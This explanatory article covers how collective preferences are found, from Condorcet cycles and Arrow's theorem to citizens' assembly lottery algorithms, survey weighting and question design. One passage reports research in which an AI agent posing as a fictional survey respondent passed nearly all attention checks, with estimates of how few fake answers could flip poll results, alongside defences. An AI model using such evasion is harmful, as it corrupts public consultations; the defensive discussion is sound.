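# Finding a population's collective preferences through deliberation, surveys and online forums

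## What a collective preference is and why it is hard to find

A collective preference is a choice or ranking attributed to a group as a whole, based on what its members want. An election result is a familiar example. Governments also look for collective preferences between elections, such as when they plan a road or a health service, and since about 2023 some AI developers have asked the public what rules their systems should follow. Two bodies of theory deal with how to find collective preferences. Social choice theory, a branch of economics and political science, uses mathematics to study how individual votes or rankings can be combined into a group decision. The theory of deliberative democracy holds that citizens should explain their reasons to one another before they vote. The two had little contact until the 1990s, according to *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (List, 2017),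 which reviews how they fit together.

### Coal, gas or wind

Suppose a district must choose whether to get most of its electricity from its existing coal plant, a new gas plant or a new wind farm. Three groups of equal size live there. The ratepayers want low bills, so they prefer coal, which is cheapest in this district, then gas, then wind. The coal plant's neighbours want it shut, and they prefer gas to wind because gas also works on still days. The farmers prefer wind because they would earn rent from the turbines, and they want gas least because the pipeline would cross their fields.

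| Group | First choice | Second | Last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratepayers | coal | gas | wind |
| Neighbours | gas | wind | coal |
| Farmers | wind | coal | gas |

A preference profile is the full list of rankings, one for each resident. An aggregation rule is a fixed procedure that turns a preference profile into one collective result. Majority voting is an aggregation rule, and letting one named person decide everything also formally counts as one.

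The obvious way to choose among three options is to compare them two at a time and let the majority settle each pair. Coal then beats gas, with the votes of the ratepayers and the farmers. Gas beats wind, with the ratepayers and the neighbours. Wind beats coal, with the neighbours and the farmers. If x, y and z stand for coal, gas and wind, the ratepayers rank them xyz, the neighbours yzx and the farmers zxy. Each resident's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, which the French mathematician Condorcet described in 1785. There is no Condorcet winner, meaning an option that beats every other in head-to-head votes. Whichever source the district picks, two thirds of its people would rather have one particular alternative.

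*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) points out that a cycle also gives power to whoever sets the agenda. If the council first votes between coal and gas, and then between the winner and wind, wind wins. If it starts with gas against wind, coal wins. If it starts with coal against wind, gas wins. Even though everyone's preferences stay the same, the result changes with the order of the votes, because the option left out of the first vote always wins.

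### Arrow's theorem

A natural reaction is to look for a better rule than pairwise voting. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that the search must fail, if "better" means meeting five conditions that look mild one by one:

- Universal domain: the rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- Collective rationality: the result is always a ranking, never a cycle.
- The Pareto principle: if everyone prefers coal to gas, the collective ranking puts coal above gas.
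- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of coal and gas depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they put wind.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

With more than two options, no aggregation rule meets all five. Pairwise majority voting meets four and fails on collective rationality.

The independence condition is the hardest to grasp. Suppose each person gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. In the district, all three options tie. Now suppose the neighbours come to like wind less and rank gas first, coal second and wind last. Coal moves ahead of gas, four points to three (counting each group as one voter), although no resident has changed their view of coal against gas. Rules that break this condition tend to reward people for misreporting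 their rankings. Relaxing collective rationality instead helps little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) describes the philosopher Allan Gibbard's result that if the collective ranking only has to be consistent in its strict preferences, and not in its ties, every rule this newly allows gives each member of some fixed group a veto.

Arrow allowed only rankings as input because he saw no meaningful way to compare the strength of different people's preferences. His theorem therefore does not cover rules that use scores or grades, though anyone using them must justify what a score means.

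The political scientist William Riker concluded in 1982 that "the will of the people" has no coherent meaning. Some democratic theorists responded by welcoming cycles, as Mackie (2006) records in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory By Democratic Theory*. The simplest reply is that cycles seem to be rare. The high probabilities in the older literature come from assuming that every possible ranking is equally common, which is the assumption most favourable to cycles. List calls the prediction a "knife-edge" result because, with three options and a large electorate, a slight tilt towards suitable rankings pushes the chance of a cycle towards zero. Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, likewise doubt that universal domain suits real elections, where the positions of candidates and voters rule out many profiles. Riker's conclusion therefore looks too strong. Still,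 no rule is best for every purpose, and whoever picks one needs to defend that choice.

### Single-peaked preferences

If people's rankings share enough structure, the profiles that cause trouble for the rule never arise. The economist Duncan Black identified the most important such structure, single-peakedness, in 1948. A profile is single-peaked if the options can be placed on one line so that each person has a favourite and, on each side of it, likes options less the further away they are. The line can run from left to right in politics, from urban to rural, or from cold to hot, but it has to be the same for everybody. Any single ranking is single-peaked on a line made to fit it, so the condition only restricts the rankings of a group.

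In the district, the line probably runs from coal, which is cheap and dirty, through gas to wind, which is clean and expensive. (List, Luskin and colleagues use the same three fuels as their example; wind has become much cheaper since.) The ratepayers and neighbours fit this line, but the farmers do not, because they rank both coal and wind above gas. Reordering the fuels cannot make all three groups fit, because single-peakedness with three options requires that nobody rank the middle one last, and in a cycle every option is some group's last choice.

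Now suppose the company reroutes the pipeline, and the farmers, with only cost and cleanliness left to weigh, rank wind first, gas second and coal last. Gas then beats both other options. Black proved that with an odd number of voters and a single-peaked profile, the median person's favourite is always a Condorcet winner. If people are lined up by their favourites, the median person and everyone to their left prefer the median person's favourite to any option on its right, because that option is further from their own favourites. Together they are a majority. The same argument works for options on the left. With an even number of voters, ties can occur, and the collective ranking may then not be fully consistent.

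The median favourite can be the first choice of the fewest people. Suppose there are 40 ratepayers, 25 neighbours and 36 farmers. Gas is the first choice of only the 25 neighbours, yet it beats coal by 61 to 40 and wind by 65 to 36. A population can also have single-peaked preferences and still be deeply divided, with people crowded at both ends of the line. Single-peakedness does remove the cycle and, with it, the agenda-setter's power. When everyone's preferences are single-peaked on a known line, majority voting also gives nobody a reason to misreport their ranking.

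### Three meanings of a unified preference

Someone who reports that a public has found common ground may mean that people agree on the answer, which *Two Concepts of Agreement* (List, 2002) calls substantive agreement. In the district, most residents would have to want the same fuel. People can agree in this sense and still disagree sharply about their reasons. *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2006) describes a dispute over the Bloomfield Track, a road through rainforest in northern Australia. One group wanted to keep the road because the local community needed it. Another cared most about the forest and also wanted to keep the road, because it believed tourism would win the forest more protection. A third group shared this concern for the forest but wanted the road closed.

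Meta-agreement is agreement on what the choice is about. The residents might agree that the question is how much to pay for cleaner air, and place coal, gas and wind in the same order on that scale, while still wanting different fuels. List thinks this is a more realistic aim for discussion than unanimity, but still a demanding one, because which consideration matters is often itself a moral question. If people then rank the options by distance from their favourite on that scale, the profile is single-peaked. A single-peaked profile does not prove meta-agreement, though. List and colleagues note that people can produce one by copying the rankings of politicians they identify with, without having thought about any common scale.

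People may also accept a fair rule for deciding even when they agree on neither the answer nor the subject. The losers then abide by a decision they think is wrong. Majority rule is a strong candidate when there are two options. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that it is the only rule that gives a result for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds positively to changes in votes, so that one switched vote breaks a tie. With three or more options, no rule has as strong a claim, for the reasons Arrow gave, so people may have to argue about the rule as well.

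### Surveys, deliberative bodies and online forums

Organisers who want to learn a population's preference mostly use one of three methods: surveys, deliberation or online forums. In a survey, people answer fixed questions without conferring, and pollsters report the results as percentages. The modern survey dates from the 1930s. In the 1936 American presidential election, George Gallup predicted the winner correctly from a comparatively small, selected sample, while a magazine that had collected more than two million postal ballots predicted the wrong one. Pollsters rarely ask for complete rankings, so survey percentages usually cannot show whether the majority's preferences form a cycle.

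A deliberative body is a small group of people, often chosen by lottery, who receive briefing papers and hear from expert witnesses over several days. Ancient Athens filled its juries and most of its offices by lot. The modern versions began in the 1970s with citizens' juries in the United States and "planning cells" in Germany. A citizens' assembly, a larger descendant of the citizens' jury, usually produces written recommendations. A deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin proposed in 1988, produces two sets of survey answers. The organisers interview 130 to 350 randomly chosen people, bring them together for a weekend of discussion, and then ask them the same questions again.

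In the online forums discussed here, participants write short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on one another's. Software then sorts participants who vote alike into opinion groups and lists the statements that divide or unite the groups. The best-known system, Polis, began in Seattle in 2012, and civic technologists in Taiwan used it in 2015 for a consultation on the ride-hailing company Uber. Most participants vote on only a fraction of the statements, so the resulting profile of votes has many gaps.

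### Adding up preferences or forming them

The choice of method reflects a disagreement about what a preference is. On the aggregative view, the task is to combine people's existing preferences without changing them. Its appeal is that organisers don't get to correct what the public wants. Critics often associate this view with the idea that voters are self-interested consumers, but List points out that social choice theory doesn't need to assume this, and a person's ranking can equally express their idea of the common good.

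Deliberative democrats treat people's first answers as provisional, open to change through discussion. A resident who doesn't know what a gas plant costs can have an opinion about it, but perhaps not one that should bind the neighbours. In the most ambitious version of this view, which the philosopher Jon Elster summarised in 1986, voting becomes unnecessary because "a rational discussion would tend to produce unanimous preferences." Hardly anyone now defends that as a prediction. Very few organisations manage to run on pure consensus, and the Quakers are the standard example of one that does.

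The more common position is that people should talk first and vote afterwards. Miller (1992), in *Deliberative democracy and social choice*, linked this position to Black's result by arguing that discussion tends to make preferences single-peaked. Deliberative polls have since given this claim some support. List raises an objection from the political theorist David van Mill: fully open discussion may increase the number of considerations people care about and bring the cycles back, whereas discussion restricted enough to prevent this may owe its orderly result to the people who ran it.

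### The objection that unity hides conflict

Agonist theorists, who regard conflict as a permanent and healthy part of democracy, think the search for a collective preference is misconceived. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, Mouffe (2000) argues that some conflicts of value have no rational solution, and that no procedure for discussing them is neutral, because every procedure rests on practices and commitments that some people do not share. Closing a discussion therefore always excludes something. Mouffe calls consensus "a temporary result of a provisional hegemony" and argues that describing it as reasonable conceals the power that produced it. Mouffe also expects practical harm, because people who find no real opposition in politics lose interest in it or turn to movements that treat opponents as enemies. Mouffe thinks democracy should instead teach people to see opponents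 as adversaries, which means fighting their ideas while accepting their right to hold them.

Difference theorists make a related criticism of deliberation itself. Iris Marion Young argued that appeals to the common good tend to favour the powerful, and that asking disadvantaged people to set aside their particular concerns also excludes the personal stories they use to express them. Lynn Sanders objected that prizing calm, rational argument favours people who already command attention. An equal right to speak may not solve this problem. Lupia and Norton (2017) argue in *Inequality is Always in the Room* that deliberation has limited power to legitimate a decision even when the procedure looks equal.

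Dryzek and Niemeyer accept the critics' point about agreement on the answer, but reply that there are other kinds of agreement. People can keep their conflicting values and still recognise the other side's as legitimate, which is one form of what Dryzek and Niemeyer call meta-consensus. Mouffe's distinction between an adversary and an enemy relies on something similar, because it depends on some shared view of which positions deserve respect. Dryzek and Niemeyer's hardest case is a series of meetings on HIV policy in Colorado, where the 60 to 70 participants included gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. Neither side converted the other, but they agreed in writing that prevention methods should suit communities with "a range of moral perspectives". On that basis, the gay activists accepted moral education in schools and the fundamentalist Christians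 accepted sexually explicit material aimed at gay men, though each side disliked the measure it accepted.

This answers the charge that deliberation must aim at unanimity. It answers the charge about power less well, because someone has to decide what the disagreement is about. Dryzek and Niemeyer concede that political leaders can manufacture a shared frame. They suspect this happened in Australia's debate on becoming a republic, when opponents of the proposed model persuaded many voters to see it as a question of trusting politicians. They want participants to discover the common dimension for themselves, and they accept that it should stay open to challenge. This matters in the power district, where agreeing that the question is cost against clean air would remove the cycle but also exclude the farmers' complaint about the pipeline, unless they could put it back on the agenda.

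## Deciding who is asked

The farmers can put the pipeline back on the district's agenda only if some of them take part. Organisers have four main ways to recruit participants: admit anyone who turns up, draw a random sample, fill quotas from people who have signed up to answer surveys, or run a lottery with quotas among volunteers, which is the usual modern form of sortition. Each method brings in different people, so each supports a different claim about what the public wants.

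### Who ends up taking part

Open participation attracts people who have heard about the consultation, have time for it and care about the result. Organisers of Polis conversations often recruit this way. Organisers can learn from the responses which arguments and complaints exist, but the share of participants who support a proposal may be far from the share of the public who do. Having more participants doesn't fix this. In 1936 the Literary Digest received more than two million postal ballots and still wrongly predicted that Landon would beat Roosevelt in the US presidential election.

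In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. This justifies a margin of error. If a share p of n randomly chosen people agree with something, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which comes to 3 percentage points for 1,000 people who are evenly split. The formula assumes that everyone who is selected responds, but many people refuse, and the error this causes doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

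Commercial pollsters often use quota panels instead. They keep a list of people who have agreed to answer surveys for small rewards, and they take respondents from it until the sample matches the census by age, sex and region. But nobody knows how likely a given resident was to be on the list, so to make any claim about the public, pollsters have to assume that people who join survey panels think like others of the same age, sex and region.

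In sortition, organizers invite people at random, as for a probability sample, and then select from those who accept to fill quotas, as for a quota panel. It suits tasks that take days and that most people will decline. The panels' votes make poor opinion polls because the panels are small, since even a perfect random sample of 158 people has a margin of error of about 8 points. Organizers can defensibly say that a varied group, resembling the public on the quota traits, reached this conclusion after studying the question.

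Organisers can combine a lottery with open participation. The 2004 assembly that reviewed British Columbia's voting system chose its members by lottery, and also held 50 public hearings and read 1,603 written submissions from the public. The members used the hearings and submissions to collect arguments, but made the decision themselves.

### Letters and volunteers

The technical report of British Columbia's Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform records the selection of members in unusual detail. The province's election agency drew 200 names from the voters' list in each of 79 electoral districts, half women and half men, in proportion to the ages of the district's residents. In many districts too few people replied, so staff sent more letters to the age groups that were short of volunteers. They invited up to ten men and ten women per district to a local meeting, explained the work, and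 put the names of those still willing into envelopes. Then they drew one man and one woman for each district.

| Stage | People |
| --- | --- |
| Received a letter | 23,034 |
| Volunteered | 1,715 |
| Received an invitation to a meeting | 1,441 |
| Attended | 964 |
| Stayed in the draw | 914 |
| Won a seat | 158 |

About 7.4% of the letters produced a volunteer, which is a good result by later standards, since response rates are typically 2% to 5%. *Before the assembly*, a guide by the advisory organisation DemocracyNext, says that organisers often send 10,000 to 30,000 invitations. Simon Fraser University's *Burnaby Community Assembly* reports that more than 26,000 were sent in January 2024 for a single Canadian city.

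The Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform (2003) stated on its website that each British Columbian had a one-in-13,492 chance of becoming one of its 158 members. This is an average, and individual chances varied widely. Someone who would never volunteer had no chance, while the 914 people in the final draw each had about a one-in-six chance. Volunteering also varied with age. People over 70 made up 14% of the adult population but 7% of the volunteers, and those aged 56 to 70 made up 17% of the population but 23% of the volunteers.

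The sociologist Ratner reports in *British Columbia's Citizens' Assembly* that non-citizens, people not fluent in English, and anyone who had held or sought political office in the previous two years were excluded. The draw produced no Aboriginal members, although several Aboriginal people had been among the first 15,800 names, and the provincial cabinet approved two extra seats for Aboriginal members. A lottery can miss a tiny group. If 1% of the people in the draw belong to it, 158 independent draws will miss it about one time in five. At 3%, the chance is below one in a hundred. An organiser who wants to be sure of including a small group therefore has to reserve a place for it.

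### Quotas and the feasible panels

British Columbia could use a separate draw for each sex and district because nobody belonged to two districts. Most assemblies now set quotas on several traits that overlap, such as age, education and region, and one person counts towards all of them. Flanigan and Volić give the conditions that a panel must meet. Let N be the pool of volunteers and k the number of seats. For each group g, such as women or people under 30, the organisers choose a lower limit ℓ(g) and an upper limit u(g). A panel P, drawn from N, is feasible if

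- |P| = k, so the panel has exactly k members, and
- ℓ(g) ≤ |P ∩ g| ≤ u(g) for every group g, where |P ∩ g| is the number of panel members who belong to g.

A selection algorithm is a lottery over the feasible panels. A volunteer's selection probability is the total probability of the panels that include them, and the selection probabilities of all volunteers add up to k, the panel size.

Suppose the power district's council invites 100 graduates and 100 non-graduates. Eight graduates and two non-graduates volunteer for a panel of four, with two seats for each group. Both non-graduates are certain to serve, and each graduate has a 25% chance. No lottery with these quotas could give every graduate a higher chance, because eight people share two seats. Without quotas, each volunteer would have a 40% chance.

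The gap between the groups' chances in the draw is less unfair than it looks, because the quota offsets the difference in volunteering. Graduates were four times as likely to volunteer and then had a quarter of the chance in the draw, so two of every hundred people invited from each group ended up on the panel. Within each group, the panel still includes only people who volunteered.

Choosing which groups get quotas is a political decision. A quota on education guarantees seats for non-graduates, but farmers have no such guarantee unless someone adds a quota on occupation or location. In Burnaby, the organisers put the lottery criteria to a local advisory committee.

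### Raising the smallest chance

The fairest lottery is easy to see in the example, but with seven overlapping quotas and hundreds of volunteers, even finding one panel that meets every quota is a hard computing problem. Older software filled the seats one at a time, choosing at random among people who seemed unlikely to break a quota later. It usually found a panel, but nobody controlled each volunteer's chance of being chosen.

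*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) introduces an algorithm called LEXIMIN, which makes the lowest of the volunteers' chances of selection as high as the quotas allow. Among the lotteries that achieve this, it makes the second-lowest chance as high as possible, and so on upwards. The software doesn't have to list every feasible panel, because a lottery over a fairly small number of panels can always produce the best set of probabilities. It starts with a few panels, finds the fairest lottery over them, and adds the panel that would improve the result most. It repeats this until no panel would improve the result, at which point the lottery is provably as fair as possible.

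The team compared LEXIMIN with the older software on ten real volunteer pools. In nine of them, the older software gave some volunteers almost no chance of being chosen. The largest pool had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, so the average chance was 6.4%. The volunteer least likely to be chosen from that pool had at most a 0.03% chance under the older software and a 2.6% chance under LEXIMIN. Across the ten pools, a median of 46% of volunteers had a lower chance under the older software than anyone had under LEXIMIN.

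The people nearly shut out were those with many traits that were over-represented in the pool, such as a degree. Their higher rate of volunteering did not make up for this, because the volunteers least likely to be selected typically had less than a hundredth of the average chance. People say yes 2% to 5% of the time on average, and a hundred times that rate would exceed 100%.

LEXIMIN also allows a public draw. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers turned the algorithm's lottery into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and drew three digits from lottery machines. Volunteers could check their own chance of selection by counting the panels they were on. Panelot, a free website that offers LEXIMIN and related algorithms, drew 1,071 panels in 2024 and 2025, according to Flanigan and Volić.

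### Who serves with whom, and who lies

Two lotteries can give everyone the same chance of selection but differ in which panels they can produce. The council in the example could sort its eight graduates into four fixed pairs and draw one pair. Each graduate would keep a one-in-four chance but would always serve with the same partner, and 24 of the 28 feasible panels could never occur. LEXIMIN tends to have this weakness because it uses few panels.

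de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, instead give every feasible panel the same chance. Their algorithm, MAXENTROPY, has the same effect as drawing k volunteers at random, again and again, until a draw happens to meet the quotas. (Doing it literally would take far too long.) It produced a panel in 78 of 86 real selection problems. Its panels contained about a tenth more distinct combinations of traits than LEXIMIN's. The price is less equality: the smallest selection probability averaged 3.4%, compared with 8.0% for LEXIMIN and 2.1% for the old software.

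A second version first fixes LEXIMIN's probabilities, then spreads the lottery over as many panels as possible. It keeps nearly all the extra variety, so it is the most attractive option when it works, but it solved only 48 of the 86 problems in the time allowed.

Volunteers report their own traits, so they can lie to improve their chances of selection. If one of the eight graduates claims to have no degree, three people compete for the two non-graduate seats. The liar's chance rises from one in four to two in three, and the two honest non-graduates are no longer certain of a seat. Under LEXIMIN, a lie can raise someone's chance from almost zero to almost one as the pool grows. Baharav and Flanigan, in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024), therefore treat resistance to such lies as a goal alongside equal chances. Their algorithm slightly lowers the smallest chances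 to limit the largest, because people gain most from faking a trait that nearly guarantees a seat. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that, under certain assumptions about the pool, MAXENTROPY limits the gain from lying as well as any algorithm can.

Some of the people chosen then drop out. In British Columbia, six of the first 158 had to be replaced before work began, because five withdrew and one died. Staff drew substitutes from the remaining envelopes for the same district, according to the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform's *How members were selected*. Replacing people is harder when quotas overlap, because one departure can leave several groups short. Flanigan and Volić describe a 2025 algorithm that chooses replacements in advance by testing them against many simulated dropout patterns.

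### What quotas cannot repair

In the example, only two of the 100 non-graduates who got a letter volunteered. Those two may trust the council more than the others do, enjoy meetings more, or be angrier about their bills. The panel then has the right number of non-graduates, but they may not be typical. No selection algorithm can correct this, because it can only choose among people who volunteered.

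De Azevedo and Gölz measured a milder form of the problem. They removed one quota at a time from the real selection problems and calculated how often the panels would have met it anyway. For many of the removed quotas, no panel in LEXIMIN's lottery met the quota. MAXENTROPY did better because every feasible panel can occur in its lottery. But the test covers only traits that volunteers had reported on a form. It doesn't measure how volunteers differ from people who refused in trust, confidence or temper.

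Organisers can detect a hidden difference by asking people about it. DemocracyNext notes that some assemblies add quotas on attitudes, which in the power district could mean current views on the coal plant. To set such a quota, organisers need a good estimate of those attitudes in the whole population, which has to come from a survey that some people will also refuse to answer. The other approach is to persuade more people to accept the invitation.

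### Pay, childcare, translation and outreach

British Columbia's assembly paid its members $150 per meeting day and covered travel, meals, lodging and daycare. It also repaid childcare costs for people who came to the selection meetings and brought along some new mothers' partners to look after their babies during sessions. Only one of 161 people (the members and their chair) withdrew over eleven months, and attendance was close to perfect. This record fits the view that practical support keeps people involved. It doesn't show how much the support contributed, because there was no comparable assembly without it and the members had already agreed to a year of weekend meetings.

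Experiments with postal questionnaires give firmer evidence on whether paying people raises response rates. A 2009 Cochrane review, which pooled many randomised trials, found that a cash incentive nearly doubled the odds of a reply. The same effect would raise an assembly's response rate from 3% to about 5.5%. But a questionnaire takes minutes and an assembly takes several weekends, so the effect on assemblies could be smaller or larger. A higher response rate also helps only if the extra volunteers include the kinds of people who were missing.

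The effect of some barriers is clear without an experiment. British Columbia's rule on English, for example, excluded everyone who wasn't fluent. DemocracyNext recommends live interpretation or a paid "language buddy" to accompany the member, as well as wheelchair access and equipment for people with hearing or sight loss. These measures allow people to take part whom quotas alone couldn't reach, but don't ensure that they will volunteer.

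Organizers can also change who gets a letter. British Columbia sent its later mailings only to age groups with too few volunteers, but its staff concluded that a larger first mailing, of 250 letters per sex in each district instead of 100, would have worked better. DemocracyNext accepts sending extra invitations to groups that seldom reply. This adds more of their members to the final lottery, so one or two unusual volunteers don't have to represent a whole group. DemocracyNext also thinks that the strongest motive for taking part is a public authority's promise to act on the result, and that paying for childcare can't replace that promise.

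### Weighting and its limits

Survey researchers can correct an unbalanced sample after collecting the answers. They multiply each answer by a weight, which is the population share of the respondent's group divided by that group's share of the respondents. Suppose 40% of the power district's residents have degrees, but 70% of survey respondents do. Each graduate's answer then counts as 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, and each non-graduate's as 0.6/0.3, or 2. If 60% of the graduate respondents and 30% of the non-graduate respondents favour wind, the raw result is 51% in favour and the weighted result is 42%.

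The correction makes the estimate less precise because it relies more heavily on fewer people. A standard measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 700, so the survey is about as precise as a random sample of 700 people. More extreme weights can reduce precision severely, and weighting can't correct for a group with no respondents.

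A worse problem is that weighting assumes the people who answered in each group resemble those who didn't. Suppose half of all non-graduates favour wind, but the survey found only 30% because opponents are angry and reply more than twice as often. True support in the district is then 54%, and weighting has increased the survey's error from three points to twelve. Weighting usually helps, but a survey that matches the census on every published trait may still be badly wrong.

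Weighting also can't make up for people missing from a discussion. An organiser can count one young participant's survey answer three times, but that person can't supply the arguments two other young people would have made. Assemblies therefore need to recruit to quotas before they meet.

### False respondents

Everything so far assumes that each participant is one real person, but in an open online consultation somebody may register several accounts. If 240 people vote for a statement and 260 vote against it, 25 duplicate accounts voting for it would turn the defeat into a win by 265 to 260. Where software also groups participants who vote alike, one person's duplicate accounts can look like a group of people who share an opinion.

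AI agents make fake survey responses cheaper and more varied. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood described an agent that answered surveys as a consistent, fictional person. It passed 99.8% of attention checks, questions meant to expose bots and careless respondents. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 false answers would have changed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 American presidential election.

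These results show that an agent can pass the usual checks, but not how many agents are answering real surveys, which is the figure a pollster most needs. So few fake answers were enough partly because that election was close, and the same 52 would hardly matter on a question that splits 70 to 30. This is little reassurance for consultations on divisive subjects, where margins are often narrow and some people would gain from a false result. Language models have improved since 2025, so organisers should not rely on questions that supposedly only a human can answer.

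The better safeguards control who can take part. If an organiser picks names from a population register and posts each person a single-use code, each invitation can produce at most one response, although the recipient could still let an AI system fill in the form. Open consultations can verify each participant's identity once and store it separately from the answers. Organisers can also interview a random subset by telephone or face to face and compare the results with the online ones. Publishing the number of deleted accounts lets outsiders judge the damage.

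Identity checks put off people who lack documents or distrust the authority running the consultation, and those people are often under-represented already. This is less of a problem for assemblies that meet in person. In British Columbia, for example, candidates had to attend a meeting and confirm in public that they were eligible.

### Simulated respondents

Some researchers deliberately use language models in place of respondents. They give a model a profile of a person, with age, education, political views and perhaps earlier survey answers, and ask it to respond as that person would. Repeating this for a thousand profiles produces a simulated survey at very low cost.

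The accuracy of simulated respondents depends on what the model knows about each person and on what the researcher wants to learn. In 2024 a team led by the computer scientist Joon Sung Park had a model simulate 1,052 Americans using transcripts of two-hour interviews with them. The simulations matched the participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Using interviews also narrowed the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups to about 8 percentage points, from about 12 when the model had only demographic descriptions. But interviewing a thousand people for two hours each uses up most of the money that simulation would save.

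Simulations based on demographic profiles alone do worse on differences between groups. In 2024, the political scientist James Bisbee and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers with a large American election survey. The overall averages were close, but the simulated answers varied too little. When they estimated how opinions depend on personal traits, 48% of the estimates from simulated answers differed significantly from those from human answers, and about a third of those that differed pointed in the opposite direction. Newer models may do better, though Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, still regard language models as fragile tools for describing what a population thinks.

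Zhu and colleagues tested a more modest use, predicting how a change in circumstances shifts people's decisions. They repeated three foreign-policy experiments with GPT-4o playing the participants. One experiment tested whether people take more risks when a choice is worded in terms of losses. Some of the original participants had decided alone, some in groups of equals, and some as advisers to a leader. The simulation reproduced the human result in all three individual experiments, and the effect had the right direction in five of the six group comparisons. This is encouraging but weak evidence for groups, since random guessing would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time. The human results were also published in 2022, so they may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Zhu and colleagues recommend using such simulations to choose which experiments are worth running with people.

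A bolder proposal is for an AI system to consult simulated people whenever someone asks it a contested question. It would choose perhaps ten from a pool of a thousand and write an answer that reflects their range of views. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) prove that a suitable ten can approximately represent a much larger population, with large like-minded groups represented roughly in proportion to their size. How good the guarantee is depends on how closely the simulations match the people they stand for. The experiments compare the chosen individuals with the simulated pool, not with real people, so they don't test whether the pool is accurate.

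The case for simulated respondents is strongest before a consultation starts, when an organiser can use them to find confusing questions or discard weak designs without wasting anyone's time. Zhu and colleagues also found that adding simulated answers to a small, unbalanced human sample sometimes improved an estimate, as long as real answers were used to correct them.

Simulated participants are a flawed substitute for real ones, however accurate they become, because they raise only objections that were already in the model's training data or in the profiles someone wrote. A farmer consulted about a pipeline can tell a council something it didn't know, and can also refuse to accept the result.

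## Choosing the question and the form of the answer

A council that picks its participants fairly can still determine the result by how it poses the question. In the power district, the majority's preferences among the three fuels form a cycle, so leaving any one fuel off the ballot decides which of the other two wins.

### Who writes the question

The question's scope matters as much as the list of options. "Which power plant should we build?" excludes the option of insulating homes so that the district needs less power. Wording also affects the answers. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, far more people say the government spends too little on "assistance to the poor" than say it spends too little on "welfare".

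People also tend to choose from the answers they are offered. *Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) describes an experiment that asked people what they value in a job. Nearly everyone who was given five possible answers picked one of them, but almost 60% of those who answered in their own words gave an answer that wasn't among the five.

Even when the public can submit options, someone still sets the agenda. In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of a public budget, but a smaller group usually draws up the shortlist. Flanigan and Volić think this stage has immense power over the result, and note that researchers have studied it much less than the vote. Online forums have a similar stage. The organiser of a Polis conversation writes the prompt, can add the opening statements, and can require approval for each new one (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues,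 *Polis*, 2021).

No single party should control the scope, the options and the wording. The authority that will act on the result has to set the scope, since a district council can't carry out a recommendation about national taxes. But it often has a stake in the answer, so it shouldn't write the options alone. A reasonable arrangement is for people on opposing sides to agree on the wording, participants to add options, and the organiser to publish every rejected option with the reason. If the two sides can't agree on a wording, the organiser can put each version to a random half of the respondents and report both results.

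### Eight forms of answer

*How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) describes a trade-off between ballot formats: simpler ones take less effort but capture coarser preferences.

| Form | What it shows | What it hides | Effort | How to combine the answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating scale | How much someone likes each option | What they would give up for it | Low | Average or median |
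| Ranking | The order of the options | The size of the gaps between them | High for long lists | Points for each place (the Borda count), or pairwise majorities |
| Approval | Which options someone supports | Their order, and whether they are worth the cost | Low | Count approvals |
| Pairwise choice | Which of two options someone prefers | Whether they like either | Low per pair, but there are many pairs | Share of contests won |
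| Agree/disagree votes | Views on other participants' statements | Strength and priorities | Low per statement | Vote shares, or opinion groups |
| Knapsack ballot | What someone would buy with the whole budget | Their second-best purchase | Moderate | Fund projects in order of votes |
| Quadratic voting | The direction and relative strength of views | Who cares more overall | High | Votes for minus votes against |
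| Free text | Reasons and new options | How many others agree | High | No voting rule works until someone sorts the answers |

Small design choices within one form of answer also matter. In *Simple Surveys* (2019), people who rated items on scales of 5 or 100 points tended to choose moderate values, which a yes-or-no question doesn't allow. In approval voting, the organiser has to decide how many options each voter can approve. In *Rank, Pack, or Approve* (2024), Gelauff and Goel recounted ranked ballots from 31 participatory budgeting elections as if voters had approved only their top one, two, three, four or five projects. Changing this number affected the resulting budgets more than switching between versions of the Borda count did.

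A complete ranking shows how a person would vote on every pair of projects. But few people can put 30 projects in order, so organisers usually ask only for the top few. In an experiment reported in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (2023), ranking projects by value for money seemed to be the hardest task for paid online workers. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) proposes choosing questions step by step as the answers come in, instead of showing everyone a long list.

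Agree/disagree votes are better for mapping opinions than for setting priorities, since someone can agree both that bills should fall and that the district should build the most expensive plant. A later section explains how software finds opinion groups in these votes. Free text is the only form that lets a respondent reject the question. The answers used to be laborious to read, but *Dynamic Surveys* (Lei, Ladenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to combine written answers with countable ones. Someone still has to check the categories, and if a respondent doesn't mention the pipeline, we can't tell whether they object to it.

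### Wiki surveys

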